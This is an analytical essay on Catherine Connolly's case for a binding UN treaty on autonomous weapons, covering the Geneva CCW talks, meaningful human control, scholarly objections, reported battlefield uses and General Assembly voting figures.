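# Catherine Connolly's Case for a Binding UN Treaty on Autonomous Weapons

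## Who Catherine Connolly is and where autonomous weapons are debated

Catherine Connolly is a scholar of international law who argues that states should negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a human choosing them. She says that most states in the UN talks on the subject already want such a treaty, but that a small group of heavily armed states has kept negotiations from starting. The group can do this because the talks, held in Geneva, run by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Connolly makes her case most fully in *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), published in the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*. In *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, Overton (2026) reported that thirteen years of talks had produced no binding rules.

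Connolly argues that many states favour a treaty and that the consensus rule is preventing one. Official statements and votes can show how many states favour a treaty, but it is harder to establish that the consensus rule is the cause, since the states that object in Geneva might also refuse to join a treaty that others wrote elsewhere.

### Career and published work

Connolly, who is not the Irish president of the same name, has a BA in international relations and a PhD in international law and security studies from Dublin City University, and an MA in war studies from King's College London. She then worked in Dublin City University's School of Law and Government and held an Irish Research Council postdoctoral fellowship. In 2021 she joined Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. According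 to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition from its formation in 2012 until 2021.

There she managed Automated Decision Research, the monitoring and research team that Stop Killer Robots created in 2021 and launched in 2022. The team kept two public databases. One recorded states' positions on a treaty, based on their votes and their official representatives' statements, and held 173 state profiles by the end of 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 Automated Decision Research year in summary*. The other, new that year, described 25 weapons systems with varying degrees of autonomy. The team did not consider all 25 to be autonomous weapons and included some to show where the technology was heading. It also searched news reports for uses of such systems in current wars, sent newsletters and wrote briefings for diplomats.

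Automated Decision Research's *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023) illustrates the method. The researchers collected passages on human control over weapons from states' submissions to the Geneva talks and sorted them by theme, such as whether a user can predict what a weapon will do. They found similar language almost everywhere, in statements from Austria and Costa Rica but also from Russia, China and the United Kingdom. This is better evidence of a shared vocabulary than of support for a treaty, because a government can endorse human control in a working paper and still prefer no new law on it.

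Connolly's 2024 article asserts that a majority in Geneva wants binding rules and a small group blocks them. As support, it cites one of these databases, the state positions monitor that her team maintained. A campaign's research arm has an interest in a high count of states in favour, but the monitor's entries draw on public statements and votes, so a sceptic can check each one.

Connolly's first substantial publication for Stop Killer Robots was *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), a short explainer whose notes name her as the author. "Digital dehumanisation" is the campaign's term for reducing people to data that machines then use to make decisions about them. Connolly starts with civilian cases: an algorithm that sets students' grades, a bank's software that refuses a mortgage, a welfare system that wrongly flags someone for fraud, and a facial recognition match that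 leads to the arrest of the wrong person. She argues that an autonomous weapon aimed at people also reduces them to data and acts on it, with injury or death as the result. The civilian cases mostly illustrate error and bias, which better software might reduce, but her complaint about dignity would apply even to a weapon that never misidentified anyone.

The explainer opened a public series on the theme, which the campaign launched on 7 December 2022. In the first video, Hayley Ramsay-Jones of the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International interviewed Connolly (SGI, 2023). Connolly also appeared in *AI, Part 3*, an episode of the technology podcast Traceroute, alongside Mar Hicks, a historian of technology at the University of Virginia. The 2024 article is longer and more focused on law than either, and is the only one of the three that sets out a treaty.

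The campaign's speakers on record at the UN are people other than Connolly. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director, spoke for Stop Killer Robots (2025) at the Geneva talks in March 2025, and Yanitra Kumaraguru spoke for it at the General Assembly's disarmament committee that October. Connolly's team addressed diplomats in 2023, at a side event in Geneva and before the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States, but the campaign credits the team without naming a speaker.

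The start of Connolly's time as manager is clearer than the end. SGI gave her that title in February 2023, and so did the biographical note to her article in 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *Our team*, a staff list from August 2025 or later, names two researchers under Automated Decision Research but not Connolly. An undated list from Stop Killer Robots includes neither her nor the team. It is apparently the later of the two, because it gives the number of member organisations as over 300 instead of over 250.

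### What counts as an autonomous weapons system

Connolly defines autonomous weapons systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", a definition she takes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes respect for the law of armed conflict. A person launches or activates the weapon, which then triggers a strike itself when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a generalised pattern such as a heat shape or a radar signature. The user does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

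According to Connolly's explainer, the sensors may be cameras, heat detectors or pressure sensors, alone or in combination. Software compares their readings with the profile, and the weapon attacks if they fit and otherwise does nothing. Quoting the ICRC, she writes that it is "the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike ...". People still write the profile and choose where to release the weapon, but they decide about a category of target, possibly hours earlier, and nobody decides about the particular truck or person that the weapon hits.

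The definition depends on two functions, selecting the target and applying force to it. A drone that navigates by itself but waits for an operator to approve the attack does not meet it, however advanced its software. Neither does a system that only recommends targets, such as the Israeli tool known as the Gospel, which Connolly's team classed in 2023 as decision support. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, and a weapon with a crude sensor can meet it. UN documents usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

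It is harder to tell whether anyone has used such a weapon than whether one exists. In 2022 Connolly named two loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find something to strike, as systems of concern already in use. They were the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian KUB-BLA. A UN panel had reported the Kargu-2's use in Libya and described it as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The KUB-BLA was reportedly in use in Ukraine. But in a 2024 article she wrote that there were no verified reports of a weapon both choosing a target and attacking it without human approval. The two positions are compatible because manufacturers advertise autonomous modes, but wreckage or video from a battlefield rarely shows whether the operator had switched one on. Her team's 2023 summary expressed the same reservation about the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that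 had reportedly attacked military targets in autonomous mode.

### Geneva and New York

States have argued about these weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). ICT4Peace's *Geneva Talks on Autonomous Weapons* explains that states adopted the convention in 1980 to limit weapons with indiscriminate or excessively injurious effects. It now has 128 parties. The convention is a framework, and its attached protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. Protocol III, for example, restricts incendiary weapons, and Protocol IV bans blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become another protocol or stand alone, and diplomats use the phrase "legally binding instrument" to cover both.

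Campaigners favor the laser protocol as a precedent because states agreed it in 1995 as a pre-emptive ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the 69th UN General Assembly First Committee* (2014) cited it as proof that such a ban on autonomous weapons was achievable. But it is a slightly awkward precedent for a complaint about procedure, because the CCW produced it under the consensus rule, which allows new law when no party is determined to block it.

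A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the CCW's detailed work on autonomous weapons. Despite its name, it is a meeting of state delegations. It met for five days in March 2025 and five in September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also presented its work to delegates in New York, as UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* describes. The GGE can negotiate a treaty only if the parties to the convention give it a mandate to do so. The parties meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. Under a mandate to "consider" or "discuss", the group can draft and revise text but cannot conclude an agreement.

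The mandate, the group's reports and even the rules of a meeting require consensus. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting only if the other parties restricted the role of observers, and delegates met informally instead (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Consensus ensures that any measure adopted has at least the acquiescence of the states that build the weapons, which is a serious reason to accept the rule for weapons law. However, it also lets those states block any measure.

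In the UN General Assembly in New York, by contrast, every UN member has a vote and no state has a veto. Its members include states such as Nigeria that had not joined the CCW when Connolly's team surveyed positions in 2023. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a draft resolution before the full Assembly does. States discussed autonomous weapons there for years under the general heading of conventional weapons. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and held its first meeting devoted to them in May 2025, which Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed as a turning point. Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so they do not oblige any state to change what it builds or buys.

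The General Assembly can start a negotiation by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. States can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (2022) urged governments to take one of these two routes and leave the CCW, where it considered the talks stalled. Objecting states would then lose their power to block a text, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

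The argument over procedure began before Connolly joined it. Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in 2013, and CCW parties began informal expert meetings the next year. The GGE replaced those meetings in 2017. In March 2019 Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019), told delegates that "a small group of states have limited the ambition of the majority". Connolly would write almost the same sentence five years later. The parties could have moved from discussion to negotiation at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. A majority of countries called for talks on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch, which sits on the campaign's steering committee. A small number of major military powers objected, many of them states that were developing such weapons. At the same conference, Russia and Cuba blocked an Irish proposal even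 to hold informal consultations on the protocol about incendiary weapons. After eight years of talks on autonomous weapons, the parties settled for a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

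## The treaty she argues for, and the objections to it

In *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Connolly argues that states should prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons: those that nobody can use with meaningful human control, and those designed or used to target people, even where the user has that control. All others would remain legal, subject to positive obligations, which are duties that govern how a state designs and uses them. Diplomats call this mixture of bans and regulation the two-tier approach, and both Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC support it.

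The treaty would cover more weapons than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) notes that some air defences, such as Israel's Iron Dome and the US Phalanx gun, have had a degree of autonomy for years, though within narrow limits on targets, area and time. Several governments want to exclude such defences because militaries have used them for decades without legal controversy, according to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's report on states' views. Human Rights Watch prefers a broad scope, so that states would have to assess every weapon of this kind and the definition would not leave out any dangerous type. Under Connolly's proposal, an interceptor that fires only at incoming rockets would probably be legal but regulated.

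### What meaningful human control requires

Connolly bases her argument for control on the fact that a match with the target profile, rather than the user, triggers the strike. Because the user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where, she infers that the user may be unable to make the judgements that international humanitarian law requires. The rule of distinction allows an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to verify the target and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. These judgements all depend on facts about a particular place and time, such as whether a bus has stopped beside a targeted tank.

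Not knowing the specific target does not by itself make an attack unlawful, and Connolly accepts this, because her proposal would allow some autonomous weapons under regulation. Artillery crews also fire without knowing exactly whom they will hit, which can be lawful if the commander can judge the likely effects of the attack as a whole. The problem arises when a weapon operates over such a wide area, or for so long, that what the user knew at launch no longer applies to the place where it strikes.

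She makes control concrete through three requirements:

- **Predictability.** The user can anticipate what the weapon will do in the setting where it will operate.
- **Understandability.** The user knows how the weapon functions, including what will trigger it, and what its effects are likely to be.
- **Limits on duration, area and scale.** The user can restrict how long the weapon runs, where it may strike and how much force it may apply.

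The limits matter most for her legal argument because they keep the user's knowledge from going out of date. Quoting the ICRC, she writes that they help a user to be "reasonably certain upon launching the attack" that it will comply with the law. In its own submission to the United Nations, Stop Killer Robots added that the user should be able to explain the effects of an attack once it is over.

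Connolly gives no figures for any of this. She says that control depends on context, and cites the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) for the view that where one kind of measure is inadequate, others may have to compensate. That is sensible, since an hour over open sea is different from an hour over a city. But she also wants to prevent control from becoming a "box-ticking" exercise, and without figures two governments could disagree about whether the same deployment was legal.

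### An illustration: one munition, three deployments

This example is invented and does not come from Connolly. A commander sends a loitering munition over four square kilometres of a valley for half an hour, with a limit of one strike. Its target profile is the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle. Scouts have just watched the valley and seen enemy tanks and no civilian traffic. The commander knows what triggers the weapon and can foresee roughly what it will do. Neither ban applies, but the positive obligations do, and the commander has met them by setting the limits and checking the valley.

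Now the army releases several of the same munitions over a whole province for five days. The software and the profile have not changed, but by the third day refugees may be driving past the tanks, or a crew may have surrendered. Nobody can use what they knew on day one to judge whether a strike on day four is proportionate. If the munition has a timer and a geographical boundary, a commander who failed to set them has broken the treaty's positive obligations. If it has no such settings, it falls under the ban on weapons that nobody can control.

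The border between the two tiers is less clear than this suggests. In its United Nations submission, Stop Killer Robots would also ban systems whose "environment of use" makes control impossible, so a weapon could be legal in a desert and prohibited in a town. That test works for a ban on use but less well for a ban on production, which Human Rights Watch also wants, because a manufacturer cannot know where an army will send the weapon.

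In the last version, the army again limits the weapon to the small valley and half an hour, but loads it with the target profile of a human body. The ban on targeting people prohibits this attack even if the commander has as much control as in the first case and every person in the valley is an enemy soldier.

### Machines that target people

This ban has the narrower support. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), only 12 of 58 submissions from states and international bodies mention such a ban. Connolly defends it on two independent grounds.

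One of her arguments is that machines cannot make the distinctions the law requires. A weapon aimed at people would have to rely on proxies such as weight, heat shape, movement or biometric data, which do not reveal whether a person is legally protected. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the hostilities. Connolly adds that an attacker must first work out whether humanitarian law applies at all, and whether the person is already in the attacker's hands, like a prisoner. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022), a report by her team, quotes Gerard Quinn, then the UN special rapporteur on disability rights, who questioned whether such weapons could judge if an assistive device makes a disabled person a threat.

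Better technology might answer this objection. *Killed by Robot or Human* (2025), a law-journal article on autonomous weapons and dignity, notes that critics consider machines incapable of identifying lawful targets in many such cases, "at least for the time being". In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, published in the same journal issue as Connolly's article, Nathan Wood argues that unreliability affects how, when and where an army may use a weapon but does not support a conclusion about the whole class. If a future system recognised surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do, the argument from error would count in its favour. On its own, that argument therefore justifies strict testing or a moratorium better than a permanent ban.

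Connolly's other argument for the treaty is about dignity. She writes that targeting people on the basis of sensor data "amounts to reducing people to data points". This is the complaint behind the term "digital dehumanisation". Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life, and that the violation of dignity would remain even if technology solved the problem of assessing targets.

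Maciek Zając, a Polish philosopher, rejects the dignity argument in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, also in that issue. He argues an army that attacks enemy combatants lawfully already respects their worth as far as it can, given that they are trying to kill its own side. Those who appeal to dignity would have to name a specific duty that a lawful attack by machine violates, and he thinks they have not. He suspects that people find the argument intuitive because they picture unlawful killings. He also wants any objection to apply to other weapons, and artillery shells are as incapable of respecting life as drones are.

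The line Connolly draws between people and vehicles has a precedent in the law on landmines. In an anti-personnel mine, the pressure plate is a sensor and a person's weight is a crude target profile. Most states have banned these mines by treaty while leaving anti-vehicle mines legal. However, they drew that line mainly because mines go on maiming civilians for years after a war. Zając would accept this as the right kind of reason because it concerns harm.

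Vehicle crews are a harder problem for her. In the valley, the munition kills the crew of a tank that nobody specifically decided to attack. Connolly quotes the ICRC's objection to "substituting human decisions about life and death with sensor, software and machine processes". If that substitution is what makes an attack wrong, the strike on the tank is wrong too, yet her treaty would permit it. The ban is consistent only if what is wrong is sensing and classifying a human body. Her article gives both reasons and does not discuss crews.

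### Is existing law enough?

Governments that resist a treaty mostly argue that international humanitarian law (IHL) already covers autonomous weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots, Australia told the UN in 2024 that there is "no express IHL requirement" for a weapon to be under human control. Australia wants states to agree on how existing law applies to these weapons before they pursue new law. Brazil, which supports a treaty, replied in effect that the requirement is implicit, because nobody can apply distinction, proportionality or military necessity without human control.

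Australia is right that existing law does not expressly require human control, but this supports its position less than it seems to, because a treaty with that requirement would add something to the law. A government can still oppose the requirement on its merits, but it has to explain what is wrong with it beyond its absence from existing law.

Canada raised a stronger objection in its submission to the United Nations, saying it was unclear "what gaps in the current international framework a new instrument would seek to fill". Canada opposes fully autonomous weapons, partly because it holds that a weapon without human involvement would break humanitarian law. If such weapons are already illegal, a treaty banning them might only repeat existing law.

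The parts of Connolly's proposal differ in how much they would add to existing law. The ban on uncontrollable weapons would largely clarify it, since most governments agree that an army may not use a weapon whose effects it cannot direct. The obligations on duration, area and scale would be more specific than anything in current law. The ban on targeting people would fill the clearest gap, because existing law allows an army to kill enemy combatants and has no special rule about doing so by sensor and profile. This ban is therefore her best answer to Canada, but it has few declared supporters. Even Austria, which leads much of the diplomacy for a treaty, takes a more cautious position. In its submission to the United Nations, it proposes prohibiting only those systems whose way of targeting people offends human dignity or public conscience, which leaves room to argue that some do not.

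She can also point to enforcement. States that have joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality, and Canada offers its own reviews as a safeguard. But according to the United Nations report, no provision governs how states conduct these reviews, and no rule requires them to publish the results. Relying on existing law therefore means relying on each government to check its own weapons, usually in private. China insists on consensus and on settling definitions first, but it told the UN that there is "considerable uncertainty" over whether existing humanitarian law is adequate.

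### Who has to prove what

Zając argues that supporters of autonomous weapons bear the burden of proving that the weapons can comply with the laws of war. Opponents must justify every other reason for a ban, because a state that gives up a powerful weapon may leave its citizens less safe. He names Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea as countries whose survival depends on their own and their allies' military strength, and says that anyone who asks them to forgo a capability must give them a weighty reason.

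He thinks one example defeats the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the laws of war. He imagines unmanned fighters that attack enemy aircraft only inside a zone closed to civilian traffic, where there would be no civilians to hit. Everyone aboard a hostile aircraft there is a combatant, and at the ranges where the fighters would engage, a crew can surrender only by bailing out.

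The example refutes the case for a total ban, but Connolly does not propose one. It involves a bounded zone, a known type of target and a predictable weapon, which is roughly what her positive obligations require, so the fighter would probably be legal under her treaty. Connolly and Zając also agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Zając accepts that armies should not deploy autonomous weapons that fail rigorous testing, expects many designs built with machine learning to fail, and says that his own side has yet to develop adequate tests.

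Connolly warns that autonomous weapons would make it easier to go to war, spread to armed groups and blur responsibility for unlawful attacks. Zając answers that terrorists and repressive governments already ignore the law, so another treaty would hardly restrain them. But a treaty can also limit terrorists' access to these weapons by reducing the number that states produce, sell and lose. Zając takes the risk to nuclear stability more seriously, though he notes that only certain types of autonomous weapon threaten nuclear forces. Connolly also calls the military benefits "unproven". Zając grants that they are somewhat speculative but assumes them for the sake of argument, so he weighs dignity against security benefits that nobody has measured.

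### Evidence from the battlefield

Connolly wrote in May 2024 that no fully autonomous attack had been verified, so she evidently did not count the UN panel's account of the Kargu-2 in Libya. The targets of that reported attack were retreating soldiers of Khalifa Haftar's forces, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023).

In June 2026, Ukrainian outlets relayed a *New Scientist* article in which the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described a trial near Bakhmut about two years earlier. According to Syzov's (2026) retelling in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, the drones lost contact with their operators once they entered a set area, then searched for targets and attacked them. Destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were found there afterwards. Shpodareva (2026), in *Без оператора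 і без зв’язку*, wrote only that the drones may have killed people. That caution is reasonable, because the story comes from a developer and the attacks were inferred from what remained on the ground.

The other case has physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), which summarised a *New York Times* investigation. Ukrainian investigators examined this drone and others and concluded that Russia lets software choose the final target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that they found a small Nvidia computer on board with object-recognition code they could still read.

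Readable code is better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure, although it comes from one side in a war. Whether the attack meets Connolly's definition depends on what the operators did. They directed the drone toward a specific place, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). If they picked the petrol station and the software only steered the last stretch, a human chose the target. If they picked an area and the software found the target inside it, as the investigators believe, the drone was an autonomous weapon and her 2024 statement is out of date. Either way, the deaths do not show that the drone carried a profile of a person, since it hit a wall.

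Lavender, the best-known use of military AI, falls outside her treaty's definition. It is an Israeli system that reportedly rates people in Gaza as possible targets from features such as their communication patterns and social media connections. Stop Killer Robots' *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* states that it is "not an autonomous weapon", because a human decides to strike and carries out the strike. The campaign still cites it as an example of digital dehumanisation and loss of control, pointing to a reported error margin of 10% and to officers who had approval to adopt its lists without checking the reasons behind them.

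If those reports are accurate, a human can approve each strike and still exercise little judgement. Connolly's two bans would not prevent this, because they cover weapons that both select targets and apply force. Human Rights Watch wants the treaty to include a general duty to keep meaningful human control over any use of force. That duty might prevent it, since it regulates conduct instead of a type of weapon.

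### Binding rules or something less

In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a 2026 opinion piece, Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI objects that both camps frame the debate as "ban or bust", with a binding treaty as the only outcome that counts as success. His research with a colleague found that policymakers are weighing many options, including political declarations and guidance on how existing law applies. Some see such steps as a foundation for later law. The GGE's rolling text, which leaves the legal form of its contents open, could serve that purpose. Zając, in *Beyond Deadlock*, likewise proposes regulations that he thinks most states could accept, with regional bans or a promise of no first use as stricter fallbacks.

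"Ban or bust" misdescribes what Connolly wants the rules to contain, since her treaty would leave many autonomous weapons legal, but it is a much better description of her insistence that the rules be binding. She rejects non-binding principles and declarations because she sees them as a way for powerful states to "distract the international community", and because a government can abandon a declaration without breaking any law. Blanchard acknowledges that some policymakers share her worry and fear that a modest agreement would prevent a stronger one. He also concedes that a franker debate might reveal more disagreement between states than the current one. But guidance on, for example, time limits for loitering munitions could affect how armies use them now, and Connolly's article does not explain why states could not adopt such guidance while they negotiate a treaty.

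## How many states want a treaty: regional conferences and General Assembly votes

Connolly's 2024 article opens with an appeal from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, neither of whom represents a government. In 2023 Guterres called on states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. That October he repeated the call jointly with Spoljaric, and they described the autonomous targeting of people by machines as "a moral line that we must not cross". The 2026 date did not bind any state, since a Secretary-General cannot open treaty negotiations on his own authority.

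Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres urged delegates at the Review Conference in Geneva that November, in a video message, to move towards negotiating a binding instrument. He had set 2026 as the deadline for finishing a treaty, but states had not yet started negotiating one.

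Connolly writes that a "growing majority of states" wants new law on autonomous weapons, citing mainly regional conferences and a vote in the General Assembly.

### What the conferences committed states to

Three of the texts she cites come from regional groups. Latin American and Caribbean governments issued the Belén Communiqué in Costa Rica in February 2023. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September. Members of ECOWAS, the West African bloc, agreed on the Freetown Communiqué in Sierra Leone in 2024.

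*Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes three regional positions, and the quoted passages differ in strength. CARICOM's members resolved to "encourage the pursuit" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The Belén passage calls meaningful human control "paramount", and the Freetown passage expresses concern about deadly force without it. A government could endorse either of these without wanting a treaty. But Connolly's evidence is stronger than her quotations suggest. Article 36's *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, a briefing by a British disarmament organisation, describes all three regional positions as commitments to negotiate new law.

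These are political declarations, so a later government can drop them. They also overlap, because Caribbean states belong to both the Belén and CARICOM groups. Connolly also cites a resolution of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments. It shows that legislators are concerned, but they do not decide how their governments vote in Geneva.

The Vienna conference that Austria hosted in April 2024 was much larger, with 144 states and more than 1,000 participants. Austria's foreign minister called the moment "the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation". Attending did not commit states to anything, but the Austrian chair afterwards wrote a summary affirming a "strong commitment to work with urgency" for an international legal instrument. By August 2024, Stop Killer Robots counted 32 states that had endorsed the summary, fewer than a quarter of the number that attended.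 The endorsements are a better measure than attendance of what states committed to at Vienna, but a missing endorsement is not a sign of opposition, because many governments that back a treaty elsewhere had not endorsed the summary.

### The General Assembly resolutions

Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons through the General Assembly every year since 2023. The table lists votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

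| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (78/241) | 164 for | 152–4–11 | Request for a report on states' views; a separate agenda item for the following year |
| 2024 (79/62) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states |
| 2025 (80/57) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Call on CCW parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" |
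| 2026 | 163 for | — | Concern about the negative consequences of autonomous weapons |

None of the first three resolutions opened treaty negotiations or asked another body to open them. The 2023 resolution, which Connolly says won resounding support, came two months after the joint appeal but includes neither the 2026 deadline nor the word "negotiations". It also recognises that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances", which made it easier for sceptical governments to support. Connolly reads the vote and the conferences as a sign that many states want to move the talks out of the CCW, but the resolution asked states to address the problem "in particular through" the CCW's own expert group.

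Stop Killer Robots does not treat these votes as votes for a treaty. Its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the 2025 text did not reflect what the campaign regards as the majority's wish to launch negotiations urgently. A government's position on the resolution can also differ from its position on a treaty. Australia told the UN in 2024 that it did not support negotiating a binding instrument, but it neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained.

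Russia has been the most consistent opponent. It announced a vote against the first draft, according to the official UN record of the 2023 committee meeting, and voted no in the next two years. In 2024 only Belarus and North Korea joined it, according to the American Society of International Law's briefing *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*. A year later there were six opponents. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the newcomers as Burundi, Israel and the United States. China abstained, as did Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

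The American vote is the most important change. It fits a broader shift, since the United States also went from yes to no on a separate resolution about military AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the US delegation opposed that second resolution because it feared "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. The same objection would apply with more force to a treaty.

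In 2025 the Assembly also voted on individual paragraphs, which gives a closer measure of support for negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the results. The paragraph on "future negotiations" passed by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions. It received 26 fewer votes in favour than the whole resolution, mostly because fewer states voted on it (157, compared with 177 on the full text), though the number of abstentions also doubled. The 138 votes somewhat overstate support for a treaty, because the paragraph did not specify that the resulting instrument would be binding. Another paragraph, which noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument, passed by 140 to 3, again with 14 abstentions.

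The votes support the word "majority" better than "growing". Human Rights Watch (2024) called the 166 votes of December 2024 a record, but the total fell to 164 the next year. In the First Committee, support fell from 164 in 2023 to 156 in 2025, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that it recovered to 163 on 29 October 2026. Support has been high and roughly flat since the first vote, with little room to grow in a body of 193 members.

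### The New York consultations of May 2025

The 2024 resolution's one practical result was a round of informal consultations in New York. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) welcomed them as the first talks on the subject open to all states, whether or not they had joined the CCW. Ninety-six states, about half the UN's membership, attended in May 2025.

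Russia's delegate told the First Committee that the consultations had amounted to a limited number of states repeating well-known positions, according to an automatically generated transcript (UN, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The complaint has some basis, since half the membership stayed away from a meeting meant mainly to bring in states left out of the Geneva talks. It is a less convincing reason for not holding another, because governments that have not yet formed a position may need more than one meeting. The Assembly's 2025 resolution did not order a second round and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without setting a date or format.

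### What governments wrote to the Secretary-General

The 2023 resolution produced something more informative than the vote, because it invited governments to set out their views in writing. The UN had received 91 replies when Connolly's team reviewed them in August 2024. Of these, 58 came from states, groups of states or international organisations, and the team sorted them as follows:

| Position | Submissions out of 58 |
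|---|---|
| Some form of prohibitions or regulations | 47 |
| A standard of human control | 36 |
| Negotiation of a binding instrument | 35 |
| The CCW as the preferable or appropriate forum | 27 |
| A ban on systems that target people | 12 |

About 60% of the submissions therefore backed a treaty, but this does not mean that 60% of states did. Only 49 of the 58 submissions came from individual states, so roughly three-quarters of the UN's members sent nothing of their own. CARICOM's submission counts once although it represents more than a dozen countries, while an EU member such as Bulgaria appears both separately and within the EU's reply. Governments also chose whether to write, and those with a strong interest in the subject were more likely to do so.

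At least 12 submissions supported rules of some kind without clearly supporting negotiations on a binding instrument. Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, called for "standards and regulations" but had not declared a position on a treaty. Supporters of a treaty also proposed different rules for it. Cuba proposed to regulate semi-autonomous weapons, including drones, many of which fall outside Connolly's definition because a human chooses the target. Chile wanted armies to avoid using autonomous weapons in cities.

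Nearly half the submissions, 27 in all, favoured the CCW, which Connolly considers blocked, and some of those came from treaty supporters. This complicates her argument that many states want a more inclusive forum. Chile and Bulgaria asked for a new protocol to the CCW. Brazil accepted continued talks there but wanted states to explore "all avenues of negotiation", and Costa Rica called for an open mandate within the UN.

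### 130, 98 or 76

In 2026 Stop Killer Robots published three totals for state support, and they measure different things. The largest is 130, from *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for governments. It is the number of countries, including states outside the CCW, that have expressed general support for a binding instrument at any time since Automated Decision Research began monitoring them.

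The total of 130 states was built up over several years, so it may include some whose support has since weakened. Argentina, for example, supported a treaty in its 2024 submission but abstained on the General Assembly's resolution in 2025. The abstention is a reason to treat 130 as an upper limit on the number of firm supporters, although it does not withdraw Argentina's earlier statement.

The second figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which counted supporters at the mid-point of a single meeting, the Review Conference in November 2026. It is more current than the figure of 130, and lower partly because some of the 130 are not parties to the CCW. AFP, a news agency with no stake in the count, similarly reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that a majority of states favoured a binding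 agreement, while the United States and Russia were reluctant.

The smallest figure, 76, is the number of states that have said they would negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft text. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 46 states had said so by the end of 2025. Another 26 did in March 2026, many through a statement by the African Group, and four more in September. Seventy of the 76 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Some of the 76 have never explicitly backed a legal instrument and so are not among the 130. They can support the draft because the GGE's mandate leaves open whether the result would be binding.

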